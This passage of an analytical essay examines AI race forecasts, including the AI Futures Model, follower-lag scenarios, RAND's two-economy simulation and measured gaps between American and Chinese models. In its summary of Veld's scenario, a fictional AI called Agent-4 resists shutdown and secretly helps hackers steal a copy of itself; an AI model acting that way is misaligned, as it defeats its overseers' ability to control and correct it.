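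AI Futures Project has since accepted the point. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. Its scenario gives OpenBrain two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind going into 2027. There, OpenBrain couldn't spend two months on safety without losing the lead to another American company, whatever DeepCent did.

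Dean also counts Chinese chip production, though someone who reads only the story could miss this. He expects Chinese factories to produce chips in large quantities, but about three years behind Nvidia's in quality. Together with smuggling and weakly enforced export controls, this keeps China's share of the world total roughly constant while that total grows tenfold. He gives no separate figure for domestic output, so it is hard to tell how much a faster Chinese build-up would change the result.

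Run 2's equation gives a rough estimate of how DeepCent's lag depends on its compute, ignoring sabotage. If DeepCent had 15 per cent of the world's AI compute in August 2027 instead of 10, its two-month lag would grow to about 2.5 months by December instead of 3.2. If it had as many chips as OpenBrain, the lag would stay at two months.

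## What changed in the later model and scenarios of the AI 2027 authors?

For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how much each milestone would speed up research. The AI Futures Model, which they published with Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner in December 2025, calculates the speed-up instead. It also combines the forecasts of when AI takes over coding and how fast progress goes afterwards, which AI 2027 kept separate.

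The takeoff now starts with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff using 5 per cent of its compute. This is a lower bar than AI 2027's superhuman coder. The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, is also easier to reach, because it still has to match the project's best researcher but no longer has to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. The takeoff still ends with artificial superintelligence.

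### How the model works

The model repeats four steps:

1. AI takes over coding tasks one after another as it becomes more capable. Tasks that still need people hold up the rest, and quadrupling the number of coders only doubles the speed of coding.
2. Coding and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the project can run.
3. "Research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much each experiment is worth. By default, the best human researchers get 3.7 times as much from an experiment as the median one.
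4. The resulting research makes software more efficient, with diminishing returns. That raises effective compute, which sets how good the next AI is at coding and research.

The December version estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons, which measure how long a skilled person would need for the coding tasks an AI can complete.

Faster coding helps only up to a point, because experiments also need chips. If coding and compute matter equally at the start, then with the model's default settings, a project that codes 100 times as fast can run about 6.7 times as many experiments on the same chips. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the result is close to the fivefold gain that Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed in 2025.

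In the same example, a follower with half the leader's experiment compute and equally fast coding runs about 20 per cent fewer experiments than the leader at the start. Once coding is 100 times as fast for both, it runs 26 per cent fewer, and the shortfall approaches 36 per cent as coding gets faster still. The follower's lack of chips matters more as coding is automated because coding is no longer scarce.

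### When progress accelerates

Once AI does all the research, further gains in coding matter less and less, so acceleration depends mainly on taste. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, but new ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh that growing difficulty, each doubling of the research speed-up takes less time than the last, even with no new chips. AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

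With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before if taste is the only thing improving. That corresponds to an r (the returns to software research) of about 0.8, compared with Davidson and Houlden's starting value of 1.2. AI 2027's inputs made each doubling about 30 per cent shorter than the last.

The difference matters for a follower. In the example below, the leader's first doubling takes three months, and an otherwise identical follower is three months behind.

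| Each doubling takes | Leader completes four doublings in | Leader's advantage after one doubling | Leader's advantage after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent longer than the last | 16 months | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 30 per cent less than the last | 7.6 months | 2 times | 4.7 times |

The leading developer's advantage, measured here as the ratio between the two developers' research speed-ups, shrinks in the new median case and grows with AI 2027's inputs, although the lead in calendar time is three months throughout.

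Results vary widely around the median. In 38 per cent of simulations with Lifland's inputs, successive doublings get faster, and in 17 per cent they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027.

Most of the change from AI 2027 comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The new estimate is based on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various other measures. This is better than a bare guess, but research taste might not follow the same pattern.

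### How long the takeoff lasts

Lifland's simulations give a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of the Automated Coder, and a 43 per cent chance that it arrives within three years. He raises these to 30 and 60 per cent in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These effects take longer than software research, so they raise the three-year figure most.

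Kokotajlo similarly moves some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He published his distribution as a chart he drew by eye. He trusts the model less for takeoff speed than for dates, and thinks disagreements about how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than evidence about individual inputs.

The new model has a slower median takeoff than AI 2027's forecast, but gives a 38 per cent chance of going from a superhuman coder to superintelligence as fast as the old median. It also produces fewer extremely slow takeoffs, because compute keeps growing. In some runs, the intelligence explosion fizzles out, and the project then needs more chips to reach superintelligence.

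The start of the takeoff moved much further. With median inputs, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031 instead of January 2027. AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference as follows:

- about two years because early AI tools speed up research less
- about one year because the leader's compute and staff grow more slowly
- about one year because research now needs experiment compute as well as labour
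- about one year from other changes to the inputs, mostly about the growth of time horizons

Part of the two-year item corrects mistakes. The old timelines model gave too little weight to diminishing returns, and a bug inflated the speed-up from early AI.

The dates also depend on the shape of the time-horizon trend. Kokotajlo assumes that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. If he assumes a steady exponential instead, the Automated Coder arrives in 2034, five years later. If the time horizon also doubles about every four months, the faster rate seen in more recent models, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030.

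METR tested a simpler version with deliberately conservative assumptions. The median date in METR's model for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research and development is late 2032. In most runs, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035, without the full coding automation or superhuman research taste that drive the AI Futures Model. Large gaps between developers could therefore develop even if the estimates of research taste are wrong.

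### What the model leaves out about a follower

All the model's inputs, including the compute path, describe a single "leading AI project". The December post describes that project's compute growth as slower than in AI 2027.

Someone could still run the model twice, but the lag wouldn't stay constant as in Run 1, because compute in the model grows with calendar time. The lag would shrink if the follower had the same chips on the same dates, but it could grow if the follower's chip supply grew more slowly. The result therefore depends on the follower's compute path, which the user would have to invent.

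By December 2025, Kokotajlo no longer expected any company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain has in AI 2027. He still expected roughly the same sequence of events, perhaps a year or two later.

### The forecasts in 2026

The dates soon moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and reported that Lifland's had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had shortened their estimates of how long time horizons take to double, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

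In August 2026, AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the team prefers, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months. The Automated Coder would then arrive around May 2028.

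But the present speed-up is hard to measure. METR estimated it at 1.04 to 1.2 times but thought this was too low, because enthusiastic users were less willing to take part. If the true figure were 1.2, the same calculation would give May 2029. The evidence for fast growth is also weak. The speed-up reported in surveys of Anthropic's staff rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, but the first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey.

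All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for each method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have picked inputs that favoured their existing views.

The August version also simulates the training of each new model, so software improvements no longer take full effect at once. This slows the takeoff somewhat and makes very fast takeoffs less likely. In his own forecast, Halstead adds a 25 per cent chance that the takeoff must take at least six months, to allow for bottlenecks the model may lack. He also shortens many of the slowest takeoffs to allow for automated chip production.

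The forecasts now describe what happens if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it down. Earlier versions were unclear on this, and some forecasters made different assumptions.

The scenario that Kokotajlo mentioned in April came out on 9 July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with him, describe it as a proposal rather than a prediction. It relies on an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development, so it doesn't replace AI 2027's forecast of a race. The AI Futures Project website lists it as one of five plans in AI 2040. The project's blog index, which runs to 2 October 2026, lists no forecast update after August's.

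### How AI 2027 compares with events

Early in 2026, the authors estimated that events were moving about 65 per cent as fast as in AI 2027. In August, AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the later one excludes some old predictions and is based on separate grades for the speed-up from public and internal AI. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent, in early 2028.

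These grades measure the period before the takeoff, so they can't confirm the predicted months-long jump from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. Even the early comparison is difficult, because the authors now think that AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than AI 2027 assumed.

The predictions about the follower had mixed results. AI 2027 put DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026, and AI Futures Project found a gap of about seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It still considers 12 per cent a reasonable guess for China's share of AI compute, but had too little data to grade the prediction for DeepCent's share. The predicted merger of Chinese AI projects doesn't seem to have happened. AI 2027 also predicted that the leading American company would be secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. AI Futures Project doubts that Anthropic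 or OpenAI has reached that standard, although model weights may be better protected than other secrets.

### Two American rivals one month behind

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, by Steven Veld, keeps AI 2027's dates. It adds two close American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. The other main change is that OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down. DeepCent starts more than six months behind.

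The gaps between the American companies widen over the summer of 2027. NeuroMorph moves more of its compute to safety after its AI contributes to four deaths in a hospital. Elaris has more compute than OpenBrain, but it keeps its AI's reasoning in readable text, which turns out to be much less efficient. NeuroMorph and Elaris merge in October because they are worried about OpenBrain's growing lead and its safety practices.

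DeepCent catches up through theft. It steals Agent-2 early in the year, and in October Agent-4 secretly helps Chinese hackers steal a copy of Agent-4. The Chinese AI learns enough from the copy to become nearly as capable. The US government then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, and in early November the United States falls behind China for the first time. DeepCent goes from more than six months behind to the lead within a year, although for most of that time its own research is no faster than OpenBrain's.

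The stated lags are starting assumptions, and Veld chose the thefts, the merger and the shutdown as plausible events, so none of these changes comes from a simulation. The order of the events illustrates a weakness of treating the follower as a delayed copy of the leader, because one theft can remove a lag that would otherwise stay constant. According to AI Futures Project, the scenario's course depends more on the speed of takeoff than on the year takeoff begins, and much of it could happen in a similar way in 2030 or 2035.

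### One start, two winners

Romeo Dean, who wrote AI 2027's compute and security forecasts, explored the speed of takeoff more directly. *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, which he published under his forum name (romeo, 2025), tells one story until a superhuman coder arrives in January 2033 and then gives two endings.

In the fast branch, the first superhuman coder already has the research taste of a typical researcher at its company. A month later, its taste matches that of the company's best researchers. It then helps invent algorithms that need about a thousandth as much data, and the company has superintelligence by the end of the summer. Chinese spies obtain the code, but China can't easily repeat the six-month training run on user data that produced the original coder. Two other American companies develop superhuman coders two months after the leader.

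In the slow branch, AI has much poorer taste and improves mainly by learning from its work in the economy. China has more researchers than the United States and about 200 million robots to its 40 million, and uses the robots to build chip factories. By early 2034, China has pulled ahead in chip production. The two countries sabotage each other, and a Chinese blockade of Taiwan cuts the flow of new chips to the United States by 40 per cent. China reaches superintelligence in June 2035, four months before the United States. By then, a four-month lead means a huge gap in capability, and China wins the conflict that follows.

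Dean explains in a footnote why he connects takeoff speed to the winner. The United States starts with more compute, and a fast takeoff leaves China little time to catch up. A slow takeoff gives China time to produce more chips, expand its industry and use its larger numbers of people and robots.

The story's chip figures support only part of this. In early 2031, China makes half as much AI computing power a year as the Western supply chain. Over the next three years, China's annual output grows eightfold and the West's fourfold, so the two are equal in early 2034. At those rates, and ignoring the blockade, China would make almost 90 per cent as much as the West at the end of the fast branch and roughly a third more at the end of the slow one.

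The two countries' new chips don't differ enough to explain an American win in the fast branch. Chips already installed give the United States a larger advantage. From 2031 to 2033, the West makes nearly 50 per cent more computing power in total than China, and it already had a larger stock before then. The fast branch also relies on a training run that China can't copy in time, while the slow branch relies on robots, data from deployed AI and successful sabotage. Dean calls the scenario intuitive and says he wrote it in three days without much research.

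### How far the model supports the link

The AI Futures Model can estimate how long a takeoff lasts, but it doesn't include a Chinese project or the robots, automated factories and economic growth that give China its victory. The claim that a slow takeoff favours China therefore depends partly on takeoff length, which a model can help estimate, and partly on judgments about industrial growth and conflict.

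Dean's slow branch lasts 29 months, which isn't slow by the model's standards. In 57 per cent of Lifland's simulations, takeoff takes more than three years from the somewhat easier Automated Coder milestone. Lifland expects automated chip production to shorten some of those takeoffs, but it would also help whichever country could build factories faster.

The starting date matters as much as the speed. If the takeoff began in mid-2030, Lifland's median from April 2026, and lasted 29 months, it would end in late 2032, more than a year before Chinese chip production catches up in Dean's story. With Kokotajlo's median, it would end in late 2030. Dean has also become less optimistic about China's chipmaking progress, and now places the story's pace at about his 30th percentile instead of his median. An early takeoff could therefore favour the United States even if it was fairly slow. This fits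 *Why America Wins*, an older post from the project that predicted an American lead over China in the near future, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging and AMA*.

The model tends to pair early takeoffs with fast ones, because inputs that make AI more useful to research make takeoff both earlier and faster. Kokotajlo doubts this pairing because a late takeoff would begin with a vast accumulated stock of chips, which could make it fast too. If China had caught up in chip production by then, a takeoff lasting a few months could begin without the American compute advantage that Dean's fast branch depends on.

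## When does RAND's two-economy simulation make a lead permanent?

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, published in February 2026, includes a follower, unlike the AI Futures Model. Sytsma examines when a temporary lead in AI starts to widen by itself. The leader and follower are whole economies, either countries or blocs, so one can pull ahead simply by using more AI.

### The gaps between the two economies

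The model tracks how far the leader is ahead of the follower in four quantities:

- **Technology (x)** is how much each unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI does the work.
- **Deployment (z)** is how much AI adds to the economy's human labour.
- **Hardware (h)** is the stock of chips, data centres and power for running AI.
- **Capital (κ)** is all other productive equipment and buildings, relative to human labour.

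Each gap, marked Δ, is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means 100 times as much. The income gap combines them:

Δy = 0.3 Δκ + 0.7 (Δx + Δz)

The 0.3 is capital's share of income. Deployment counts as much as technology because Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace a person in any job. An economy with two AI workers per person, each as productive as four people, has nine times as much effective labour as it would without AI.

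Three equations give the change in each gap per year. Their letters have nothing to do with those in Runs 1 to 3.

- Δx′ = φ + λx Δx + β min(Δz, Δh)
- Δz′ = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)
- Δh′ = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

The first term in each equation is the leader's temporary head start. The three λ terms describe how a gap changes when nothing else affects it. A negative value closes the gap, as the follower imitates the leader or catches up in construction. A positive λx represents acceleration from automated research, which widens the gap because better AI helps the leader improve its AI further.

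The other terms link the gaps to each other. Using AI generates data and experience that improve the technology (β), but only as far as there is hardware to run it. Better technology leads to wider use (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). When the leader's advantage in deployment outgrows its advantage in hardware, τ reduces its deployment.

### When the feedbacks win

In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful, capital adjusts at once and the head start is over. Only two short equations matter then:

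- Δx′ = λx Δx + β Δz
- Δz′ = ρ Δx + λz Δz

Suppose both λx and λz are negative, so that each gap would close without the other. The technology gap grows only if learning from deployment outweighs imitation, which requires Δz/Δx to be greater than −λx/β. The deployment gap grows only if better technology spreads AI faster than the follower catches up, which requires Δz/Δx to be less than ρ/−λz. Both can grow together only if the first limit is below the second, which simplifies to

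β × ρ > λx × λz

If both gaps tend to close at 20 per cent a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. The lead disappears if the two feedbacks are 0.1 each, because their product, 0.01, is below 0.04, but it grows without limit if they are 0.3 each, which gives 0.09. Sytsma calls this feedback loop the development flywheel.

If λx is positive while λz is negative, the right-hand side is below zero and the gap always grows. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the initial lead, so a longer head start makes the later gap larger but doesn't affect whether it grows or shrinks.

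### Scarce hardware and slow capital

Sytsma distinguishes four cases. The table shows the main condition for a growing gap in each, when λx is negative.

| | Plentiful hardware | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | βρ > λxλz | βμ > λx(λh + μ) |
| Capital adjusts slowly | βρ > λxλz | βμ > λx(λh + μ), with further conditions involving capital |

When hardware is scarce, investment drives the feedback loop. The leader's higher income buys more chips, which run more AI. Experience with that AI improves the technology, which raises income again. Scarcity slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead through what Sytsma calls a hardware moat, because the poorer follower can't afford to build as much.

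Slow capital accumulation only delays the result. A gap in technology or deployment immediately produces 70 per cent of its eventual effect on the income gap, and the rest follows as the leader builds up capital. At the depreciation rates in the simulation, half of the remaining effect takes roughly 8 to 14 years to appear.

### What counts as decisive

Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage (DEA) as a situation in which economic feedbacks make an initial lead self-reinforcing. The gaps in productivity and income widen until the follower has no feasible way to restore balance on a relevant timescale, barring a large outside shock. A DEA doesn't require military dominance or any intention to dominate. The report's opening pages describe falling behind in this way as essentially permanent, although its conclusion says that conditions can change and the advantage can be contested.

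The simulation classifies a run using a simpler test of whether the equations make small gaps grow. If they do, and the income gap also reaches 100-fold within 20 years, the run is a DEA-100. That requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. At a 100-fold gap, a leader that invests 10 per cent of its income in AI hardware spends ten times the follower's entire annual income.

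### Two trajectories worked out

Before the random runs, Sytsma sets out four archetypes with chosen values: a scaling wall, an intelligence explosion, a development flywheel and a stable gap. All four have fast capital and a six-month head start that adds 0.5 a year to the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware.

In the flywheel archetype, every λ is −0.2, β and ρ are 0.9, μ is 0.1 and τ is 0.5. The head start adds 0.25 to each gap, and early learning raises the technology gap to 0.29. Deployment immediately outgrows hardware, so the scarce-hardware equations apply. The income gap is then 0.29 + 0.25 = 0.54, which makes the leader 1.7 times as rich as the follower.

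When the head start ends, the technology gap is growing at −0.2 × 0.29 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.17 a year. The hardware gap hardly changes at first, since investment adds 0.054 a year and catch-up removes 0.050. But the leader's better technology keeps raising its income, so the hardware gap then grows too.

The next table continues the calculation and adds the stable gap, where every λ is −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. Sytsma shows the paths only as a chart, so these numbers come from solving the published equations, simplified so that the head start ends abruptly instead of fading.

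| Time | Flywheel: technology | Flywheel: hardware | Flywheel: income | Stable gap: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 1.65 times |
| 5 years | 2.6 times | 1.5 times | 3.9 times | 1.62 times |
| 10 years | 8.4 times | 2.3 times | 19 times | 1.55 times |
| 20 years | 21,000 times | 50 times | about a million times | 1.43 times |

In the flywheel archetype, the income gap reaches 100-fold just before year 13. Despite the archetype's name, the hardware loop causes this gap, because chips limit deployment throughout. The two economies diverge slightly faster than in the intelligence-explosion archetype, for which Sytsma chose a λx of only 0.1.

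The stable gap counts as convergent, but it would take more than 30 years to halve. It converges only because hardware is scarce. With plentiful hardware, βρ would be 0.08, above the 0.0225 for λxλz, and the gap would grow.

### The ranges behind the simulation

For the main simulation, the computer draws each input independently, with every value in its range equally likely.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
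| λx, the technology gap's own tendency | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz, the same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh, the same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β, learning from deployment | 0 to 1 |
| ρ, effect of technology on deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ, effect of income on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ, strength of the hardware limit | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| AI's productivity relative to a person | 1 to 16 times |
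| Capital depreciation per year | 7 to 12 per cent |
| Initial advantages (φ, ξ, ψ), each per year | 0 to 1 |

Sytsma bases λz on how quickly people adopted smartphones, and λh on how long chip factories and data centres take to build. The range for μ runs from roughly today's spending on cloud infrastructure, a few tenths of a per cent of world income, to a wartime effort of 10 per cent. β and ρ have no precedent, so their ranges run from no effect to a dominant one.

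The upper limit of λx matters most, and its derivation has a problem. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimate that software efficiency doubles every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Automated research makes this four times as fast, adding 3 × 1.4 to the rate. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters to the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, which gives an upper limit of 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5.

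That figure is a difference in growth rates, which would add 0.5 to the gap each year. But the equation multiplies λx by the gap, so a λx of 0.5 adds 0.5 a year when the gap is 1 and 5 a year when it is 10. This turns a steady advantage in speed into an accelerating one. Real research feedback might accelerate too, but this calculation is no reason to expect it to do so at that rate.

### What the runs produce

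The simulation consists of 4,000 runs, 500 for each combination of head start and speed of capital adjustment.

| Head start | Convergent runs (fast, slow capital) | DEA-100 runs (fast, slow capital) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20%, 24% | 46%, 39% |
| 6 months | 20%, 22% | 53%, 45% |
| 12 months | 21%, 20% | 57%, 46% |
| 24 months | 22%, 20% | 62%, 58% |

The lead shrinks in 21 per cent of all runs, and the income gap reaches 100-fold in 51 per cent. The remaining 28 per cent count as DEAs although the gap stays below 100-fold. In these runs, the leader is on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years, a smaller gap than in the "convergent" stable-gap archetype. It is hard to see why a follower couldn't close such a gap, so the test is much weaker than the verbal definition.

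| Main driver | DEA-100 runs | Typical time to a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Positive λx ("intelligence explosion present") | 1,942 | about 10 years, as little as 3 |
| Hardware reinvestment | 80 | about 14.5 years for the last two drivers combined |
| Development flywheel | 2 | see above |

Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient for a DEA but not necessary. But a 100-fold gap is rare without one. About 1,500 of the 4,000 draws should have a negative λx, and 82 of those, or about one in eighteen, reached that gap. The flywheel alone almost never produces it, because growing deployment soon runs into the hardware limit.

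The label "intelligence explosion" is also broad. It applies to any positive λx, even 0.01, at which the technology gap would take 69 years to double without the other feedbacks.

### Why a share of runs isn't a probability

Sytsma writes that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions", since 40 to 60 per cent of simulations reached DEA-100. That doesn't follow, because the percentage depends on the parameter ranges chosen for the simulations.

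The range for λx runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 per cent of draws are positive. A positive λx is enough to make the gap grow, so the outcome of those runs is fixed before the simulation starts. For negative draws, the outcome depends on the scarce-hardware condition and the ranges of the other parameters. Applying that condition across the ranges gives convergence in 20 per cent of draws, almost exactly the simulation's result. The plentiful-hardware condition would give 5 per cent.

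If the upper limit of λx were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the convergent share would double to about 40 per cent. With a limit of zero, it would be 53 per cent. The shares can be read as probabilities only if every value in each range is assumed to be equally likely and the inputs are assumed to be unrelated.

Sytsma's robustness checks leave this issue open. They test modeling choices that have little influence on whether the gap grows. Lowering capital's share of income to 0.1 changes the share of DEAs by less than one percentage point, and widening the range for depreciation considerably makes no material difference. Replacing the 100-fold threshold with a 50-fold one raises the share of DEAs by about one percentage point.

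The lower limit of λx also matters. In Sytsma's fastest case, technology gaps close at a rate of 30 per cent a year. In Gan's baseline, spillover closes 10.6 per cent of the capability gap every month, which is more than four times as fast. This difference doesn't show that either rate is wrong, because Sytsma and Gan measure capability differently and Gan's rate comes from assumed targets. But if Sytsma's technology gap closed at Gan's rate and hardware were scarce, more than 95 per cent of draws would converge.

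### What the follower can do

Sytsma then reruns the DEA-100 cases with a policy response that begins once the leader is five times as rich and lasts until year 20. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips and supply chains to slow its research and hardware build-up. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each policy prevents a 100-fold gap by year 20.

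| Type of run | Policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Full-stack denial | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Intelligence explosion | Ecosystem containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| No intelligence explosion | Full-stack denial | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| No intelligence explosion | Ecosystem containment | 10% | 15% | 19% |

When medium-strength denial fails to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delays the gap by about 11 months with an intelligence explosion and by nearly five years without one.

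The assumed size of the policies' effects explains much of this. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06. Positive values of λx run up to 0.5, so the policy can turn only 12 per cent of them negative, and that share is close to its success rate. A policy that lowered λx further would do better, but we can't learn from the simulation how large a reduction a real government could achieve.

Containment does badly for another reason. It mainly changes ρ and λz, and neither appears in the scarce-hardware condition. It affects that condition only by slightly reducing learning from deployment.

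Sytsma also varied when the policies begin and concluded that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The explosion runs support acting early, since strong denial succeeds in about a quarter of them if it starts soon enough, twice the rate when it starts at a fivefold gap. In the other runs, however, strong denial works about equally well across the early starting points, and the strength of denial makes a very large difference at a fivefold gap. Those results also come from only about 80 runs.

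In the simulation, the policies cost the follower nothing, and the leader never retaliates or adapts. Full-stack denial also requires the follower to control something the leader must buy. A country that dominates chipmaking equipment has this leverage, but a follower with weaker industry may not.

### How much depends on the assumptions

RAND says all its research reports undergo peer review, and Sytsma thanks Vegard Nyaard and the economist Anton Korinek for reviewing this one. There seems to be no published independent test of the model. The report lists many limitations, some of which affect the results far more than others.

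The simulation assumes that AGI is a perfect substitute for labour, but an appendix considers imperfect substitution. If the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour is 2, using 10 per cent more AI raises effective labour by about 5 per cent when AI provides as much labour as people do, and by about 9 per cent when it provides 100 times as much. The second figure is close to the result with perfect substitution. Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution changes the timing and size of the income gap but doesn't rule out a DEA.

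That conclusion holds for elasticities above 1, the range the appendix works with. Below 1, the same formula gives the opposite result. The more AI an economy already has, the less additional AI raises output, because the work that still needs people limits total output. The leader's advantage in deployment would then matter less and less. The appendix derives its results algebraically and reports no new simulation runs, so it can't show how the shares would change.

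The simulation holds its parameters constant, so learning from deployment never runs into diminishing returns and the follower never finds imitation easier as the gap widens. These assumptions let the flywheel archetype reach a millionfold income gap. Sytsma acknowledges that if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, fewer cases would diverge, and those that did would level off at a very large but finite gap. A limit on how far software can improve would have a similar effect on the technology gap.

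Both economies save the same fixed share of their income, and μ is based on the assumption that they turn income into hardware in the same way. But a follower that was losing would have good reason to invest more. If it put 10 per cent of its income into AI hardware and the leader put in 1 per cent, it could match the leader's spending until the leader's income was ten times its own. This might break the hardware loop while the follower still has a chance.

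AI systems in the model do what their operators want, so no one loses control of them or has to slow down to make them safe. The results therefore don't account for the possibility that an economy that deployed AI faster than its rival might be more exposed to alignment failures.

The simulation also omits the theft of models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers can't prevent well-resourced states from stealing models, a huge capability lead is unlikely, provided the thieves can also use and improve what they steal. In Sytsma's equations, imitation closes a constant fraction of the technology gap each year, whereas a theft could close most of it in a day. But the hardware and deployment gaps would remain and could reopen the technology gap.

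Current evidence on the hardware moat is ambiguous. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Yet these advantages had not produced a durable gap in capability. Sytsma accepts that the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that the capability gap can be contested, but argues that efficient models don't close gaps in deployment or infrastructure. Both views can be right, because the hardware loop starts only after AI has produced a large income gap.

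### A growing gap can still be a constant delay

A lead in this simulation can be permanent without growing in clock time. The gap in Run 1 would count as diverging by Sytsma's test, even though the delay there never changes.

Converting an income gap into a delay, meaning the time since the leader had the follower's current income, requires the leader's own growth rate, which can't be calculated from equations written only for gaps. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's income would be about 17.5 years behind if the leader's income had grown by 30 per cent a year, but less than seven years behind if it had doubled every year.

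## Do the follower's assumed lag, compute and catch-up speed match the evidence?

Every simulation so far relies on assumptions about how far behind the follower starts, how many chips it has and how fast it can catch up. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 give a rough check on all three. Because AI was only beginning to speed up research then, the measurements are a much better test of the simulations' starting conditions than of how the lead changes later.

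### How far behind are the followers?

The best-measured followers are the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the strongest are Chinese, so people often use them as a stand-in for China. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January, with an average gap of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The gap has widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

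The May estimate's four-month lag and eight-point capability gap are hard to reconcile. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At that pace, a follower four months behind would trail by only about four points, so a simulation that starts with a four-month lag and the leader's average pace would produce about half the measured gap. Part of the difference may come from how the lag is measured. If it counts only the time until an open model matches a leading model, it leaves out the wait for the next open model, during which the leader keeps improving.

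Epoch AI's published scores also allow a rough estimate for China itself. The next table compares Chinese models with earlier American models that scored at least as high, or in one case almost as high.

| Chinese model | Released | Score | Earlier American model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (150.0) | 5.7 months |
| GLM-5.1 | early April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5 (150.0) | 8 months |
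| Kimi K2.6 | late April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | 5 months |

That puts China five to eight months behind in early 2026, in line with the seven months that AI Futures Project found when it graded its own predictions. But the individual scores are uncertain, and the interval for Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) is wider than the gap being measured.

Among American developers the lag is much shorter, and the leader keeps changing. Google took the top score in November 2025, OpenAI narrowly passed it in December, Google led again in February 2026 and OpenAI regained the lead in March. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 eight weeks after Google had passed that model's score, and Meta released Muse Spark about nine weeks after Anthropic had passed Muse Spark's score. The second-place American developer was about two months behind at most. AI 2027 assumed a lag of three to nine months for OpenBrain's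 domestic rivals, so the one-month lag in Veld's later scenario is closer to the evidence.

Tests of single skills show somewhat longer lags than Epoch's four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Neither test directly measures research ability, which matters most in a takeoff.

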